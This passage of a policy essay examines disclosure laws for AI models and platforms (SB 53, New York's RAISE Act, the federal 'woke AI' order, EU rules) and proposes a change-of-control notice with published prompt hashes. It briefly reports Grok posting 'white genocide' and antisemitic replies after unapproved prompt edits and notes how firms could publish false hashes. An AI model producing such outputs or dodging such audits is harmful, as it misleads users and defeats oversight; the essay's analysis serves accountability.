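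The California and New York laws define their subject more narrowly. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment limited the heaviest duties to developers above a revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The threshold is $500 million a year, as in California.

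In both states, a developer that releases a new or "substantially modified" model must publish its release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers must also publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk. The text published by the New York State Senate defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, a threshold that Grok's changed answers on abortion do not come close to meeting.

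An unapproved edit like the one xAI reported in May 2025 would not count as a safety incident either. The New York law covers unauthorised modification only if it affects the weights and somebody dies or is hurt. A large developer also sets out in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so it could reasonably decide that a fine-tuning run that changes a model's politics without making it more dangerous is not. Both laws forbid false statements about catastrophic risk but don't cover false claims of neutrality.

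### Naming the owners

Unlike SB 53, New York's law requires a large developer, from January, to file a statement of its owners with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before it can operate a frontier model there. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent or has done so in the past five years, while a publicly traded company lists only holders of 50 percent or more. Companies must refile when the model gets a new owner or the information materially changes.

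The law doesn't specify whether a 50 percent "interest" means shares or votes. Zuckerberg has most of Meta's votes but far less than half of its shares, so Meta might have to name him or nobody. American securities law treats the power to vote shares as a form of beneficial ownership, which supports reading "interest" to include votes. The same question would arise for Anthropic once its shares trade publicly, because its founders' power also comes from votes rather than a claim on the profits.

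The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but the text doesn't specify whether the list will include their owners. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company affected.

The European Media Freedom Act requires media services to name direct and indirect owners, including states, whose stakes let them affect strategy. The act wasn't written for social platforms or chatbots, but Leerssen argues that large platforms should have a similar duty. Nearly a hundred investors helped pay for Musk's purchase of Twitter, and outsiders learned their names only because a journalist, Jacob Silverman, got a court to unseal them. The size of each stake is still unknown.

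Even a complete list of owners would only identify whose decisions to watch. It would not have shown when Grok's answers changed, because they changed repeatedly while the same man controlled xAI.

### The order on "woke AI"

The July 2025 order is the only one of these rules that directly concerns a model's viewpoint. It requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply the order in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), and gave them until March 2026 to update their buying policies. In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on including both principles in all its new requests and orders for language models.

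Every vendor has to supply an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. An agency may also ask about system prompts, filters, post-training, and changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. If a vendor resells somebody else's model, the agency can ask what the vendor added. This list covers more of the ways to change a product's values than any of the other laws, and the question about foreign rules applies directly to DeepSeek.

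The answers go to the agency, though, and the memo doesn't require anyone to publish them. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements on Contractors* notes that the guidance exempts models under free, open-source licences. R1 has such a licence, so agencies don't have to ask the question about foreign rules for R1, even though it is the model to which the question is most relevant. Vought does advise agencies to check open models before use.

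Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Under the memo, agencies should "consider" asking for new disclosures when a vendor adds features, but a vendor that quietly edits a prompt has no clear duty to report it.

The order's idea of neutrality also allows developers to intentionally build in partisan judgements if the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor could argue that publishing a slanted prompt on GitHub meets the second condition. If that argument were accepted, it would at least give vendors a reason to publish their prompts.

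### The rules applied to the cases

The next table assumes that each rule had been in force at the time and had covered the users affected. This is generous to the rules, because the Digital Services Act doesn't protect users in Russia or the United States, and its duties did not yet apply to Twitter during Musk's first months as owner.

| Case | Closest rule | Would users have been told? | By whom and how soon |
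|---|---|---|---|
| LiveJournal's terms of 2017 | Digital Services Act | Yes | LiveJournal, no deadline |
| Yandex's list of 15 news outlets | Digital Services Act, if it covers a news service | Perhaps, in vague terms | Yandex, in its terms |
| Twitter stops enforcing its COVID-19 rule | Digital Services Act | Yes, if the change was "significant" | Twitter, no deadline |
| Twitter's cuts to moderators | Digital Services Act | Yes, as a staff total | Twitter, in its next half-yearly report |
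| TikTok's new American owners | Media Freedom Act, if extended to platforms | Yes | The joint venture, no set number of days |
| A retrained TikTok feed | Digital Services Act | Probably not, if the stated criteria stay the same | Nobody |
| Grok's prompt edits in 2025 | None for the public | Not by law | xAI, by choice, after May 2025 |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4.3 | SB 53 | Of the release, but not of the new answers | xAI, by the release date |
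| Refusals in R1 and in the rounded R1 1776 | None | No | Nobody |
| ChatGPT for the UAE's government | None | Unclear | OpenAI, in each affected answer, if its promise applies |
| SpaceX buys Cursor | RAISE Act, if Cursor's maker had trained a frontier model | Perhaps of the owner, but not of changed defaults | New York's office, no deadline |
| Manus under Meta | None | No record of a change to report | Nobody |
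| Claude inside Grok Bot | None | Not by law | Musk, by choice, in a post |

The Digital Services Act might not have made Twitter disclose its COVID-19 policy change any sooner. Twitter stopped enforcing its rule on COVID-19 misinformation at least three days before it posted a notice, and because the Act sets no deadline, Twitter could have argued that its notice was prompt.

For TikTok, the duty to give reasons could have been more useful than any notice about the owners. When American users saw their videos get no views in January 2026, they couldn't tell whether the cause was a power cut or a decision to suppress them. A European user whose video TikTok demotes under its rules should receive an explanation. If thousands of videos had stalled and no one had received an explanation, that would have suggested a technical fault or a breach of the law, and regulators could have demanded records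 to find out which.

Yandex had reason to hide what a disclosure rule would have required it to reveal. It could have put in its terms the same criteria for its algorithm that it gave Reiter and left out the list. The government that would have enforced the rule had itself asked for the list.

Users of Cursor and Grok Bot learned the most from statements that no law required. OpenAI published its reasons for withdrawing from Cursor, and Musk announced the addition of Claude to Grok Bot because he wanted credit for it. But companies have little reason to announce changes that embarrass them.

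### A proposed change-of-control notice

A law or an industry standard could require a notice when someone new gains the power to set a product's policy. The proposed form below is filled in for an invented chatbot.

| Part of the notice | Invented example |
|---|---|
| New controller | A named person with 61 percent of the buyer's votes |
| Date of control | 1 March 2027 |
| Levers changed | System prompt on 3 March, political filter removed on 9 March, same model |
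| Test before | Refused 30 percent of requests on political subjects |
| Test after, on 15 March | Refused 20 percent |
| Uncertainty | A drop of between 3 and 17 percentage points |
| Size of each test | 200 prompts, each asked five times |

The notice identifies the controller by voting power because a list of shareholders could omit the person in charge. It should cover changes from the day the parties agree to the deal, since Cursor began promoting Grok weeks before SpaceX owned Cursor. The tests should report results separately for users who seem conservative and users who seem liberal, because Grok's average position on abortion hardly moved between two releases while its answers to strong liberals changed greatly.

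The notice would include both a list of the levers that shape the product's behavior, such as its prompt, and test results. The list alone isn't enough because a line in a prompt can have effects that nobody at the company expects, and test results alone seldom identify the cause. The first notice could appear on the day control changes, with updates within seven days of each further change for the next two years. Users would see one line in the product with a link to the full notice.

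On 14 May 2025, Grok posted replies about "white genocide", which xAI blamed on an employee's unapproved prompt edit. This proposal would not have required any notice, because Musk already controlled the company.

Suppose instead that he had bought xAI a month earlier. If the company's account is right, its managers could have reported the edit only after they discovered it. With seven days to publish, they could have waited until 21 May, long after users had noticed. The political test would probably have missed the problem too, because it consists of political questions and these replies appeared in conversations where nobody had asked a political question. In July, the discontinued instructions that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts were active for 16 hours, a period that could easily have fallen between two tests.

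An automatic record would work better for prompts. Whenever the software loads new instructions, it could publish the time and a hash, a short code calculated from the text. Changing a single character gives a different code, and working out a long, unknown prompt from its code isn't practical. Anyone could calculate the code for the prompt on GitHub and compare it with the published one. If xAI's account of July is right, the codes would not have matched, and outsiders would have known within minutes that Grok was running on instructions they had not seen.

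This method has drawbacks. A company that uses many versions of a prompt, as Anthropic does, would have to publish a code for each and leave details such as the date and the user's name out of the calculation. A dishonest company could publish false codes, so an inspector would need to check its servers occasionally. The code would show only that the text had changed, but auditors could use it to decide when to run their tests. Since the method works whoever owns the company, it makes more sense as a permanent duty, with the full notice reserved for changes of control.

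### Compelled speech

In the United States, companies can object that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make them speak. X used this argument against AB 587, a 2022 California law that required large social media companies to post their terms of service and report to the state's attorney general twice a year. The reports had to state whether and how the company defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and include figures on how it enforced its rules.

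X sued in September 2023. A district court refused to block the law, but in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the parts about those categories were probably unconstitutional. Courts are fairly lenient when a state requires a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells, but the judges decided that these reports made a company express a view on contested political subjects. In February 2025 California settled and agreed not to enforce those parts. The duties to post the terms and report changes to them remained in force.

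A controller's name, the date of a sale and a list of changed levers look much more like the parts that survived. The test results are riskier, because somebody has to decide which prompts are political and a company might object to publishing a verdict on its own bias. Refusal rates for a fixed set of prompts would be easier to defend than a score on a left-right scale. An independent body could also publish the results under its own name, so the company would only have to permit the test. No court appears to have ruled on a notice like this, and the Ninth Circuit's decision binds only courts in the western states.

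### Security and trade secrets

Companies also argue that disclosure helps attackers and competitors, and for some filters they are clearly right. A list of the phrases that trigger a filter on bomb-making would show people what to avoid typing. But the notice needs to give only the subject of a filter and the date it changed. New York lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it requires, if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The same rule would suit the notice. Vought also tells agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights where they can.

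Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 developers already publicly describe how they protect their weights from theft. The eight include Anthropic and Google, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

A company might still describe a political filter as a security measure. A regulator could catch this only by reading the unredacted text, which would show officials in detail what the product refuses to discuss.

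### Notices nobody reads

Few people read terms of service, and few would open a table of refusal rates. Others can read these documents for them, as a long-standing user and several news sites did with LiveJournal's 2017 agreement. If companies published notices in a standard format, Open Terms Archive and similar projects could collect them automatically.

Business customers have stronger reasons to read such documents. A firm that has banned Grok from its code, for example, would want to know that the editor its programmers use now belongs to SpaceX. In the transparency index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more disclosure because they take on some of a model's risks. The index's thirteen companies are too few to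 prove this, and one of the four, Amazon, scored slightly below the overall average.

None of this helps someone who uses a chatbot alone and never follows the news. The message inside the product is meant for that person. It would have to be rare, because users would soon learn to ignore it if a company announced every prompt edit this way.

### Disclosure as political pressure

The order on "woke AI" lets officials use a vendor's disclosures to pressure it. An agency can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach of the principles, and people disagree about what counts as an "ideological dogma". If a vendor discloses a bias score, officials may therefore use it as a reason to demand a different one. China's regulator has gone further by testing how models answer sensitive questions, and companies tightened their political filters during its 2025 campaign.

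A disclosure rule could reduce this risk by limiting what officials can do with a notice. Everyone would see the notice at the same time, and the law would punish a false or missing notice but never a test result. A university or charity would choose the questions. This partly conflicts with Hickok's criticism of self-evaluation. Vendors shouldn't be the only ones to test their own models, but a government that tests them gains influence over the answers.

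A politician could still start a campaign over a refusal rate on the day it was published, and a company that expected this might adjust its product beforehand. But companies can face such pressure even without a notice. Apple may have revised its guidelines for raters in 2025 to avoid trouble with the new administration, though no public test had forced it to.
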